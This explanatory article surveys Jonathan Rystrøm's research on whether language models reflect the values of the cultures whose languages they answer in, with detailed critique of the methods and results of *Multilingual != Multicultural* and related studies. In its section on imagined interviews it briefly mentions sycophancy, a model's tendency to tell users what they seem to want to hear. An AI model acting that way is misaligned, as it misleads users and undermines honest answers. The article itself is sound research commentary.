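# Jonathan Rystrøm on the values of language models across languages and cultures

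## Jonathan Rystrøm and the question of whose values language models express

Jonathan Rystrøm is a doctoral student in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. He works on ways to evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them. Much of that work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to prompts. In particular, he studies the values their answers express on matters such as abortion, religion or same-sex marriage.

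In the main paper on this subject, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale ask whether a model that handles a language better also comes closer to the values of the people who speak it. They also ask whether a model's answers in a language such as Danish are closer to the opinions of Danes or to those of Americans. They compared model output with survey data in four languages and found no consistent link between language skill and closeness to local values. The question matters because many developers and researchers assume that bigger and more capable models will be easier to align with human values, which overlooks the fact that humans disagree.

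### Career and works

Rystrøm completed a bachelor's degree in cognitive science at Aarhus University in Denmark, then a master's in Social Data Science at Oxford from September 2022 to September 2023. According to his Reuben College biography, he has also worked as a technical consultant, helping some of Denmark's leading companies adopt language models. The Oxford Internet Institute says he began his doctorate in October 2024 and aims to develop better techniques for assessing the effects of AI systems in the real world.

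Rystrøm also worked for Apart Research, an AI safety group. His colleague Esben posted a call for interviews on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, and named Rystrøm as the interviewer for Europe. In a comment under the post, Rystrøm disclosed the job and asked readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

Rystrøm's other papers cover a wider range of subjects. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) is about trends in the coerciveness of Amazon's book recommendations. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), which he wrote alone, audits the political leanings of Delphi, a model that labels statements as ethical or unethical. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) presents a way to make classifiers of medical images fairer when data on some groups of patients are scarce.

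Rystrøm is also one of many co-authors on two other papers. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), by a team of more than 80, presents over 500 tests of text embeddings in more than 250 languages. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, so that software can find or group similar ones. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Tests of "alignment" made up 8.1% of the sample and often targeted concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who try to measure cultural values, which are also loosely defined, face both problems.

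Rystrøm's work on government concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed civil servants about supervising such systems. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 benchmark papers to see whether the tests suit public administration. Most recently, *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding models with human experts on Danish policy issues. The models were 18 to 27 percentage points less reliable than the experts, and those that did worse also tended to produce worse groupings of documents.

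### How a model acquires a slant

A language model's answers can lean one way even if nobody deliberately gives it opinions. Developers first train it to predict text, and the usual training objective rewards predictions that match how often each continuation occurs. If most people who write online about a question take one side, the model will tend to produce that side more often. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Position* that this stage may push a model towards the spread of opinion among the people who wrote its training text. Those people are drawn from those who write a lot on the internet, who are far from representative of humanity.

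In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. Developers train a separate model to predict the ratings, then tune the original model to score well on those predictions. This tunes the model toward what the average rater likes and treats disagreement between raters as noise. The result also depends on who the raters are and how much each contributes. In the Delphi paper, Rystrøm calls the danger here "tyranny of the crowd workers", a phrase from earlier work by Hannah Rose Kirk, Scott Hale and others, and points out that a few busy raters can dominate even a group whose membership is representative.

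Sorensen and colleagues tested the effect of the second stage by comparing models before and after it. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and measured how far the distribution of answers was from that of real respondents. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance rose after this training from 0.37 to 0.53 for US respondents and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese respondents. The distance also rose in all the other comparisons except the one for GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two versions were the same model before and after the second stage.

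These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and the paper presents the result as early support for a hypothesis. After feedback training, the models' answers were further from Americans' answers, as well as from everyone else's, because they were concentrated on fewer options than people's answers are. If the training had simply made the models more American, the distance from Americans should have shrunk. A model can still have both problems, a loss of variety and a tilt towards one country.

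Rystrøm's audit of Delphi is a case of political tilt in a model with public training data. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained Delphi on large collections of moral judgments by crowd workers. Given a statement, it returns probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral". Rystrøm took questions on social issues from ISideWith, a US website that matches voters to parties, turned them into statements and had another model write variations of each, since small changes of wording can change a model's output. He then treated Delphi's output as a forecast of how many people would say yes, and scored it for each political group:

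alignment = 1 − |share of the group saying yes − share predicted by the model|

If 70% of a party's supporters say yes and the model's figure is 60%, the alignment is 0.9. Rystrøm found that alignment was 0.11 higher for Democrats and 0.14 lower for Republicans than for all of the site's respondents together. Eight of the 12 parties differed significantly from the overall figure. Delphi was also badly calibrated. Its output was about as confident on questions that split the country as on questions where most people agree.

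He suggests that the crowd workers, who were disproportionately young and female, may explain the lean to the left. The audit cannot settle that, because ISideWith's users are probably not representative of Americans either, and Rystrøm concedes that he cannot fully separate their bias from Delphi's. The comparison is also inexact. Delphi's labels concern what is ethical, but many of ISideWith's questions concern what the law should be, and a person can think something is wrong and still want it to stay legal.

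### Why people expected an American slant

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale trace the expectation that models would lean towards American values to the Silicon Valley origins of many leading AI companies. The staff of these companies make the important design decisions but represent a narrow range of human experience. The companies typically train their models on text that is mostly in English, much of it American, and employ American crowd workers to rate the answers. Summing up earlier studies, Sorensen and colleagues say that many LLMs often skew "male, White, American, liberal, and wealthy in perspective".

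But these causes would not all have the same effect when a user switches language. Danes write most of the Danish text on the web. If a model's values come mainly from its training text, a prompt in Danish should bring out something like Danish values, even though Danish is a tiny share of that text. If they come mainly from the later rounds of feedback, which are mostly in English, American values should show up whatever the language of the prompt. So there was good reason to expect a US slant in English, but less reason to expect it in every language.

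### Three meanings of pluralism

A developer who wants to remove the slant has no obvious replacement for it, because people within every country disagree. In the survey data that Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale use, around 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans. A model that always gave the majority view would misrepresent a small minority in Denmark and a very large one in the United States.

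Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI that serves people with different values, rather than assuming they all share one set. Sorensen and colleagues divide it into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, and a model asked whether abortion is wrong should respond quite differently under each.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. On abortion, it would say that some consider it wrong because the fetus has a right to life, others consider it permissible because a woman has authority over her own body, and others think it depends on the stage of pregnancy or the circumstances. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part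 of the population would agree with it. It is hard to decide which less popular answers to include. One proposal is to poll people and require a minimum level of support. A 10% cut-off would exclude opposition to abortion in Denmark but include it in the United States. Without a meaningful cut-off, the model would give fringe views the same standing as well-supported ones.

A steerable model instead takes on whichever perspective the user or developer chooses. For example, it should argue faithfully against abortion when told to answer from the standpoint of Catholic teaching, and defend a right to abortion when told to answer as a liberal feminist. People who want to customise a system need this flexibility, and a model tuned so heavily to one outlook that it cannot adopt another is of little use to those who do not share that outlook. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are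 off limits. Broad labels such as "answer like a Dane" also invite caricature, because they hide the 8%.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as people in some reference population give it. If asked a hundred times for one person's view on abortion, it should oppose abortion about eight times with Denmark as the reference and close to forty times with the United States. This is useful for simulating a survey or studying a culture. It is much less useful for someone who wants advice, because they would in effect get the opinion of a random stranger. The model would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their support. And the definition can't be applied until someone chooses the population, which is awkward for a general product like ChatGPT with users in most countries.

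A single model may not be able to provide all of these kinds of pluralism at once. For example, a reply that covers every reasonable view is not a random draw from public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues accept this and recommend different kinds for different uses.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale work in the distributional tradition. They use "cultural alignment" to mean how closely a model's pattern of stances across many topics matches that of a given population. The only hint they give the model about nationality is the language of the prompt, whereas a test of steerability would tell it which nationality to imitate.

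### The World Values Survey

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compare models with populations using data from the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies. Its team ran seven waves of interviews up to 2020, putting a standard questionnaire to representative national samples. Since 2017 it has shared data collection with the European Values Study, a similar project that handles the surveys in Europe, and the World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020) combines the two. The edition that Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale use covers adults in 92 countries, with questions on the environment, work, family, politics, religion and security. Some scholars doubt that answers to the same question are fully comparable across countries, a problem that would also affect any comparison between models and populations.

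## How the paper measures cultural alignment

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compare language models with the World Values Survey, which records what people in each country think. The comparison requires a similar record of what a model produces, and most of their method is for creating one. They released a preprint in February 2025 and a workshop paper that September. Both versions use the same design, but a newer model labels the answers in the workshop paper.

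### Turning survey questions into scores

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale start with 35 survey questions on which a person can be for or against something. Some ask whether abortion, divorce, the death penalty or cheating on taxes is justifiable. Others ask about confidence in the press, whether men make better political leaders than women, or whether the government has the right to monitor emails. They exclude questions that offer several unrelated options, because these have no positive side. Some of the remaining topics are not really values, since attending religious services is a habit and whether officials count votes fairly is at least partly a matter of fact.

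For each question, the researchers decide which answers count as support. On a rating scale, these are the answers on the favourable side of the midpoint. A population's value polarity score is the share of supporters among those who answered:

value polarity score = total weight of respondents in favour ÷ total weight of respondents who answered

The weights come with the survey and adjust for the make-up of the sample. If 80% of Danish respondents support same-sex marriage after weighting, Denmark scores 0.8 on that topic. A list of these scores, one per topic, represents a country's values. The same data also give scores for everyone in the survey and, because the survey records each respondent's language, for all Portuguese speakers.

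### Ten imagined interviews

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale reject the two simplest ways to get such a list from a model, which are to ask whether it supports each statement or what proportion of people do. Models agree too readily with what they are asked about, people rarely use chatbots this way, and the answers vary too little to compare with a population's. The researchers also want to avoid sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

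Instead, they describe a researcher who interviews 10 representative citizens about a topic, and ask the model for a plausible short summary of each interview in a numbered list. They name no country. To vary the wording, they had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, write 10 versions of this template and five versions of each topic. They checked by hand that the topics had kept their meaning. For example, "Men make better political leaders than women do" became "The political arena is better suited for men than women". These are close but not equivalent, since someone who thinks politics is rigged in men's favour could accept the second and reject the first.

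The 35 topics, five wordings and 10 templates combine into 1,750 prompts, from which Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale sampled 300. GPT-3.5-turbo translated the English prompts into Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. For each model and language, the 300 prompts should produce 3,000 imagined citizens, or around 86 per topic. The researchers removed replies that ignored the format or were in the wrong language, which left between 111 and 299 replies for each combination of model and language. The lowest figure is only about three replies per topic. They also tried Llama and Mistral models but left them out because they either failed to follow the instructions consistently or always answered in English. The method works only for models that follow instructions fairly well.

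### Language as the only clue to culture

Other researchers have tested models on a country's values by telling them to imagine people from that country, or a specific person such as an 85-year-old Danish woman. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale object that real users seldom state their age or nationality. A Dane writes in Danish and would expect an answer that suits Denmark. They therefore use the language of the prompt as a proxy for the user's origin. In Portuguese, it is unclear whether the imagined citizens live in Portugal or Brazil. They leave this ambiguous on purpose, to see the model's default rather than its skill at impersonation.

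To check that language makes a difference, they compared a model's answers and found less agreement between languages than within one language. This shows that language changes the output, but not that it moves the output towards the right country, and uneven translations could produce the same result. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that prompt language and explicit cultural framing both changed models' answers, but neither overcame the models' bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. If models lean towards Dutch values anyway, a close match between answers in Dutch and opinion in the Netherlands may have little to do with the language. Comparing the same model's answers in Danish or English with Dutch opinion would help to check this.

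A language also covers more than one culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale concede that even countries may be too coarse a unit, and that language and culture are less closely linked for English and Portuguese. They partly address this by comparing each model with individual countries, with all speakers of the language and with the whole survey population.

### From labels to a correlation

A second model, acting as a judge, labels each imagined citizen's answer "pro", "con" or "null", where null means that the answer takes neither side. The model's value polarity score leaves out the nulls:

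value polarity score = number of pro answers ÷ (number of pro answers + number of con answers)

With seven pro answers, one con and two nulls, the score is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale then compare the model's scores with a population's using Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the topics from most to least popular in each set and measures how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

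The following figures are invented to show how this works. Each cell gives the share in favour, with its rank in brackets.

| Topic | Population | Model | Model with every share halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.45 (1) |
| B | 0.60 (2) | 0.50 (3) | 0.25 (3) |
| C | 0.50 (3) | 0.70 (2) | 0.35 (2) |
| D | 0.30 (4) | 0.20 (5) | 0.10 (5) |
| E | 0.10 (5) | 0.30 (4) | 0.15 (4) |

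The model agrees with the population on topic A and is one place out on each of the other four, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. For n topics without ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Halving every model share changes none of the ranks, so the correlation stays at 0.8, but the average gap between model and population grows from 14 to 22 percentage points. A majority in the halved model opposes every topic, even though majorities in the invented population favour A and B.

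The measure therefore tests whether a model puts topics in the right order of popularity, not whether the shares match, although Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale call their method distribution-based and describe cultural alignment as reproducing a population's distribution of values. A model that achieved distributional pluralism, giving each answer as often as the population does, would score 1. But a model could also score 1 while badly overstating the opposition to abortion in Denmark.

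There is still a case for using ranks. The survey shares depend on where the researchers cut each rating scale, and the model shares depend on how a judge reads free text, so 60% in the survey may not mean quite the same thing as 60% from the model. These differences don't affect a rank correlation unless they change the order. Also reporting the average gap in shares would have shown how much the choice of measure matters.

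I would worry more about how similar the countries are to begin with.

 

The value polarity scores of most pairs of countries in the study have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. Presumably more people approve of democracy than of bribery almost everywhere. A model that had learned only these shared values would score well against both Denmark and the United States. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two standard requirements for tests: convergent validity, which means that different tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a test separates that thing from others. A high correlation with Danish opinion is weak evidence of anything specifically Danish, so the differences between a model's scores for different countries are more informative than the scores themselves.

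### Weak points in the labels and the interviews

In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the prompt variants, translated them and judged the answers, including its own, since it was also one of the models under test. For the final version, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale switched the judge to GPT-4.1-mini and gave it a sample pro and con statement for each topic. They also labelled 200 statements by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 91% of these, and its value polarity scores were off by 4.5% on average. They had adjusted the prompt and the choice of judge until the results were satisfactory, so the 91% may be somewhat too high if they used the same statements throughout. The highest alignment scores rose from about 0.4 in the first version to about 0.7 in the final one. The final version also covers more models, so the new judge may not be the only reason, but a change that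 large is a reason not to read much into the absolute level. GPT-3.5-turbo still did the translations, with the manual check as the safeguard.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale justify the reduction to two sides as a simplification, and it makes a rating scale comparable with a paragraph of text, but it is cruder than it looks. It treats a person who finds divorce barely acceptable like one who sees nothing wrong with it. It also keeps survey respondents who pick a middle option in the total but drops imagined citizens without a clear view. If one imagined citizen supports a statement and nine are undecided, the model's score is 1.0.

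Because each prompt covers a single topic, the method also cannot show whether opinions are related to each other as they are in people, for instance whether the citizens who attend religious services are also the ones who oppose abortion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) introduces the self-correlation distance, which measures this by comparing the relationships between a model's answers to different questions with those in human data. The study also tested how the set-up affects results, using the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. Results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned step by step before answering, and on whether it always gave its most likely answer or drew one at random. Such choices can make a survey-based test overestimate or underestimate how similar a model is to people.

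It is also unclear whose values the imagined interviews express. A model asked to invent representative citizens may be predicting public opinion rather than expressing its own values. It could correctly predict that four in ten Americans oppose abortion, yet always take the other side when a user asks for advice. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale say that the interviews reveal the model's "latent opinion distribution" and are closer to real use than direct questions. But few users ask a chatbot to invent ten interviews, just as few state their nationality. The score most directly measures a model's estimate of public opinion among the people associated with a language. That estimate matters to anyone who simulates surveys with models. It may well influence the model's other answers too, but the experiment does not test this.

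### The standard set by *Measuring what Matters*

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale co-wrote *Measuring what Matters*, a review of construct validity in benchmarks, so it is fair to hold their own paper to its standard. Bean and colleagues began the review with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, automated screening with GPT-4o mini left 522, and expert reviewers kept 445. For each one, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims its makers based on the results. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

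The reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 27% relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

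- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose a representative set of test items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination, where a model has seen test material in training
- compare models with statistical methods
- analyse the errors
- justify the construct validity of the test

Bean and Kearns, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, quote an academic who saw these as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper" applied to AI.

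*Multilingual != Multicultural* does best on statistics. It collects repeated answers, reports uncertainty and controls for self-consistency, meaning how well a model's scores agree when the same topics come up in different words. It also meets two items on the review's checklist by varying the wording of its prompts and, in the final version, validating the automated judge. The paper acknowledges the limits of the survey it reuses, including missing countries.

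The paper only partly meets the recommendation on definition. It clearly defines cultural alignment as a match between distributions, but uses a rank correlation, which does not measure that match. The topics also may not represent a culture's values as a whole, because Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale selected questions whose format suited the method. They explain why they prefer imagined interviews to direct questions, but do not run both on the same models to see whether the results agree.

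The weakest areas are contamination and error analysis. The survey's results are public, and the models' training data may have included reports of them. This is less clearly a problem than having the answers to a mathematics test in the training data, because reports of Danish opinion do contain information about Danes. But that information could raise a model's score without changing how it treats a Danish user, and neither version of the paper describes a check for this. Nor does either version analyse which topics the models get wrong, which would help show whether a low score comes from consistent errors on a topic such as religion or from noise across all topics.

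### A test against expert judgement

*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* compares models with people on similarity of meaning rather than values, using judgements collected for the paper from a small group. In each round, Rystrøm and colleagues asked an expert to arrange 20 policy statements on a flat canvas, with similar statements close together. A second expert independently arranged the same set. Six experts, five of them from a Danish political think tank, each did 14 rounds in a half-day workshop. In a second study, six doctoral students each did seven rounds online, using English descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

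The researchers then took the statements three at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third. They scored agreement as twice the share of matching judgements minus one, so chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Like a rank correlation, this score uses only the order of the distances. They also varied how clear-cut a judgement had to be before it counted. When one statement had to be about three times as close as the other, agreement between experts reached 0.8, meaning they made the same choice 90% of the time.

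This gives the exercise a direct measure of how far people agree with each other on the same task, which the values paper lacks, and models can be judged against it. The best of the 32 embedding models still fell well short of the human level of agreement. In one of the Danish statements, a local politician complained about complicated central regulation of local government. The experts placed it near a statement that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because that law is a form of central regulation. The best model placed it nearer to "social inequality and polarisation". That model had ranked only 14th on the Danish part of MMTEB, a general benchmark of embeddings that Rystrøm also worked on.

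Part of the gap could arise because people place each statement in light of the others in its set, whereas an embedding model gives it the same position in every set. To test this, Rystrøm and colleagues combined the experts' arrangements into one fixed map. This map beat the best models by 13.5 to 29.9 percentage points, so a fixed representation could do considerably better than current models. The evidence that poor agreement leads to poor document groupings is less independent, because the human groupings come from the same arrangements.

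The 12 participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the results cannot represent people in general. The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers left out some of the experts, but all six experts in the Danish study were Danes aged 25 to 35 with advanced degrees. Rystrøm and colleagues present the results as the views of a particular group, and urge anyone who uses the exercise to document how they chose the panel.

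## What the paper found about language, capability and US bias

Rystrøm and colleagues found that greater skill in a language was associated with closer cultural alignment in all four languages for Google's Gemma models, in two for the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, and in none for OpenAI's models. They also found that all nine models were closer to US opinion than to local opinion when answering in English or Portuguese. Only one model was closer to US opinion when answering in Danish, and none were in Dutch.

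These results come from the workshop paper. The preprint covered six models, not including OLMo, and some of its results were the opposite of the final results.

### The regression in words

The paper uses Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 to test the effect of model size. Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 models range from 7 to 32 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are successive commercial products, so they differ in more than size.

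A model may score higher on alignment because it knows the language better, because its answers are less noisy, or because it is a better match in every language. Rystrøm and colleagues separate these with a linear mixed-effects regression:

alignment = the model's own baseline + effect of self-consistency in that language + effect of multilingual capability for that family in that language + unexplained variation

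The regression includes the baselines because each model contributes many alignment scores, and scores from the same model tend to be similar. It is called "mixed" because it treats the baselines as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the other effects as fixed numbers. The main results are 12 capability slopes, one for each family in each language. A positive slope means that the more capable models in a family are better aligned than less capable ones that are equally self-consistent.

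Capability is a model's average score on standard tests in the language. In the preprint, the Danish tests included one on idioms, and the Portuguese tests included the Brazilian bar exam. The English tests included school mathematics and programming, so "multilingual capability" in English is closer to general ability.

### Capability and alignment

The table shows the slopes for OpenAI and OLMo, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The last two columns show how many models have a US-centric bias.

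| Language | OpenAI, preprint | OpenAI, final | OLMo, final | US bias, preprint | US bias, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.009) | 0.068 (0.115) | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Danish | 0.009 (0.89) | 0.053 (0.522) | 0.44 (<0.001) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | −0.19 (0.004) | 0.049 (0.589) | 0.29 (<0.001) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 (0.10) | −0.30 (<0.001) | 0.008 (0.825) | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

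Gemma's slopes were positive and significant for all four languages in both versions. If capability runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the numbers suggests, OLMo's Danish slope means that a gain of 20 percentage points on the tests is associated with an increase of about 0.09 in alignment.

OpenAI's English slope was significantly positive in the preprint and significantly negative in the final version, so at least one of these results is wrong. The p-values account for random variation between responses, but not for the choice of judge or other measurement decisions, which evidently matter more. The safest finding about OpenAI, supported by both versions, is that its newer models showed no clear gain in Danish, Dutch or Portuguese.

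Each slope is also fitted to only three models. The 300 prompts per model and language make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models. Averaged from the test results in the preprint, the scores of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are within half a point of each other in English, Danish and Dutch, so in those languages the OpenAI slope is little more than a comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and its two successors. A model may also do unusually well in one language for reasons unrelated to skill. The regression has no term for this, so its p-values are probably too small.

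The published equation also lacks a baseline for each language, though it has one for each model. Suppose all of OpenAI's models were less aligned in Portuguese than in Danish for some reason other than capability. If the fitted regression matches the equation, it could attribute part of that shortfall to capability and produce a negative Portuguese slope, even if the newer models were no less aligned in Portuguese than the older ones. For both OpenAI and OLMo, the Danish and Dutch slopes are higher than the English and Portuguese ones, which would fit this explanation if the models are better aligned in Danish and Dutch overall.

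One exception is still enough to refute the assumption that alignment automatically improves with capability, and OpenAI's model family is an exception in both versions. But the evidence is too thin to say that more capable OpenAI models are worse aligned in English or Portuguese.

### How much of the result is noise

Self-consistency had a strong effect in every language, with coefficients between 0.405 and 0.723 in the final version. The preprint had a single coefficient of 0.62. Rystrøm and colleagues also repeatedly drew samples of human survey respondents, and these agreed with each other at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models were mostly less consistent than this in English, and even less consistent in the other languages.

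Some of this effect is bound to appear, because random error lowers any correlation. For ordinary correlations, the standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model scores × reliability of survey scores)

Reliability here means the correlation between repeated measurements, which is roughly what self-consistency measures. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the model's reliability is 0.25 and the survey has no error. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4. Raising the reliability to 0.75 increases the observed correlation to about 0.7, although the model's underlying values have not changed. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

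If the new judge was more accurate, less noise could account for much of the rise in the best alignment scores from about 0.4 to 0.7. Rystrøm and colleagues take the 0.7 as a sign that models have substantial room for improvement, but some of the gap between 0.7 and 1 may also be noise. But a consistent model won't necessarily score high, since it can give the same unrepresentative answers every time.

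The regression controls for self-consistency, so its slopes show whether capability helps among equally consistent models. More capable models may give steadier answers partly because they are more capable, and the regression attributes that gain to consistency instead of capability. The unadjusted scores are more useful for someone choosing between two products, who would want to know which one comes closer to local opinion overall.

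In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues wrote that alignment in Portuguese improved consistently in both model families. The unadjusted scores in the appendix support this for Gemma, whose alignment rose with size, but not for OpenAI. GPT-4-turbo scored much higher than GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo. Self-consistency followed roughly the same pattern. The final version instead gives Danish as the example of clear improvement, although OpenAI's Danish slope is indistinguishable from zero.

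### A capability threshold?

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a threshold could explain the difference between model families. Up to a point, learning a language better helps a model follow instructions in it, which improves its alignment score. Past that point, other influences matter more, such as the preferences of developers and of the people who rate answers. The smaller open models would still be gaining from better basic skills, while OpenAI's would have passed the threshold.

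The test scores in the preprint make this plausible. In Danish, Gemma's averages run from about 30% for the smallest model to 66% for the largest, while OpenAI's run from 67% to 74%. The two families barely overlap, so a curve that rises and then flattens would fit. Gemma's English results in the preprint also suggest flattening, since the 27-billion-parameter model was no better aligned with most English-speaking countries than the 9-billion one.

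But the same lack of overlap makes the idea hard to test, because any difference between Google's and OpenAI's training methods would also look like a threshold. OLMo's flat slope in Portuguese counts against the hypothesis unless even the smallest OLMo model had already passed the threshold in that language. A threshold alone would produce a plateau, so OpenAI's negative slopes, if they are real, would need something else that pulls the newer models away from public opinion.

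A better test would follow one model family from well below the supposed threshold to well above it. In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues proposed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The final version added OLMo, which covers a much narrower range of sizes.

### US-centric bias by language

A second regression estimates each model's US bias in each language, meaning how much closer its answers are to US opinion than to opinion in the countries where the language is native. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that this bias depends more on the language than on the model. They found no steady change in bias within any model family, though the smallest Gemma model was more biased than most.

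They attribute the pattern to how uniform the training text is, since Danish and Dutch text each comes mostly from one country, while English and Portuguese text comes from several. This fits the final counts, but in the preprint Dutch was one of the most biased languages and Portuguese was the least biased. Adding OLMo can't explain the reversal, because each model has a separate estimate in each language. All six original models switched from unbiased to biased in Portuguese, and the five that had been biased in Dutch no longer were. The new judge is the most likely cause. The published paper doesn't discuss the change, and I would put little weight on the training-text explanation until someone reproduces the pattern with a different judge.

 

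The English result is also limited evidence of US bias, because the "local" side combines countries as different as Kenya and the United Kingdom. A model can be closer to the United States than to that mixture even if another country is its best match. In the preprint's country-by-country scores, Gemma's best match was Canada. Something similar could happen in Portuguese, since Brazil and Portugal have distinct patterns of opinion and a model that blended them might resemble a third country more than either.

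The absence of US bias in Dutch also does not show that using the language brought out Dutch values, because *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models lean towards the Netherlands by default.

Evidence from more countries suggests that how well a model matches public opinion may depend more on whether a country is Western than on whether it has its own language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini questions about what is justifiable, in the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. The answers differed between languages but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality,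 the answers for all countries clustered around typically Western values. Danish and Dutch are therefore favourable cases. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest adding languages such as Japanese and Swahili to check whether the result holds outside Europe.

### Prompt language in newer models

All nine models are old by late 2026. Later studies have tested whether the language of a prompt is enough to bring out local values, but they have not repeated the comparison of capability and alignment within model families.

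The largest of them, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, collected 332,640 responses from 10 models to 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the models had to choose from fixed answers. Telling a model which country's perspective to take improved alignment more than prompting it in that country's language. Doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Models from different countries gave similar answers, which were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models aligned better with the United States than with China, wherever their developers were based.

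Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a similar test on newer models. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country. For each question they measured the gap between a model's answer and the distribution of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated how much each type of prompt narrowed the gap compared with a plain question in English:

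| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model answers as a person from the country | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone made almost no difference to the gap, and slightly widened it for three of the four models. It did change the answers, but mostly not in ways that narrowed the gap. Even the best prompt left most of the gap in place. For GPT-5.4, the prediction prompt reduced it from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the number of responses works out to one per question and condition, and a single answer cannot match a divided public. The gains were largest on topics such as religion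 and gender roles, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy.

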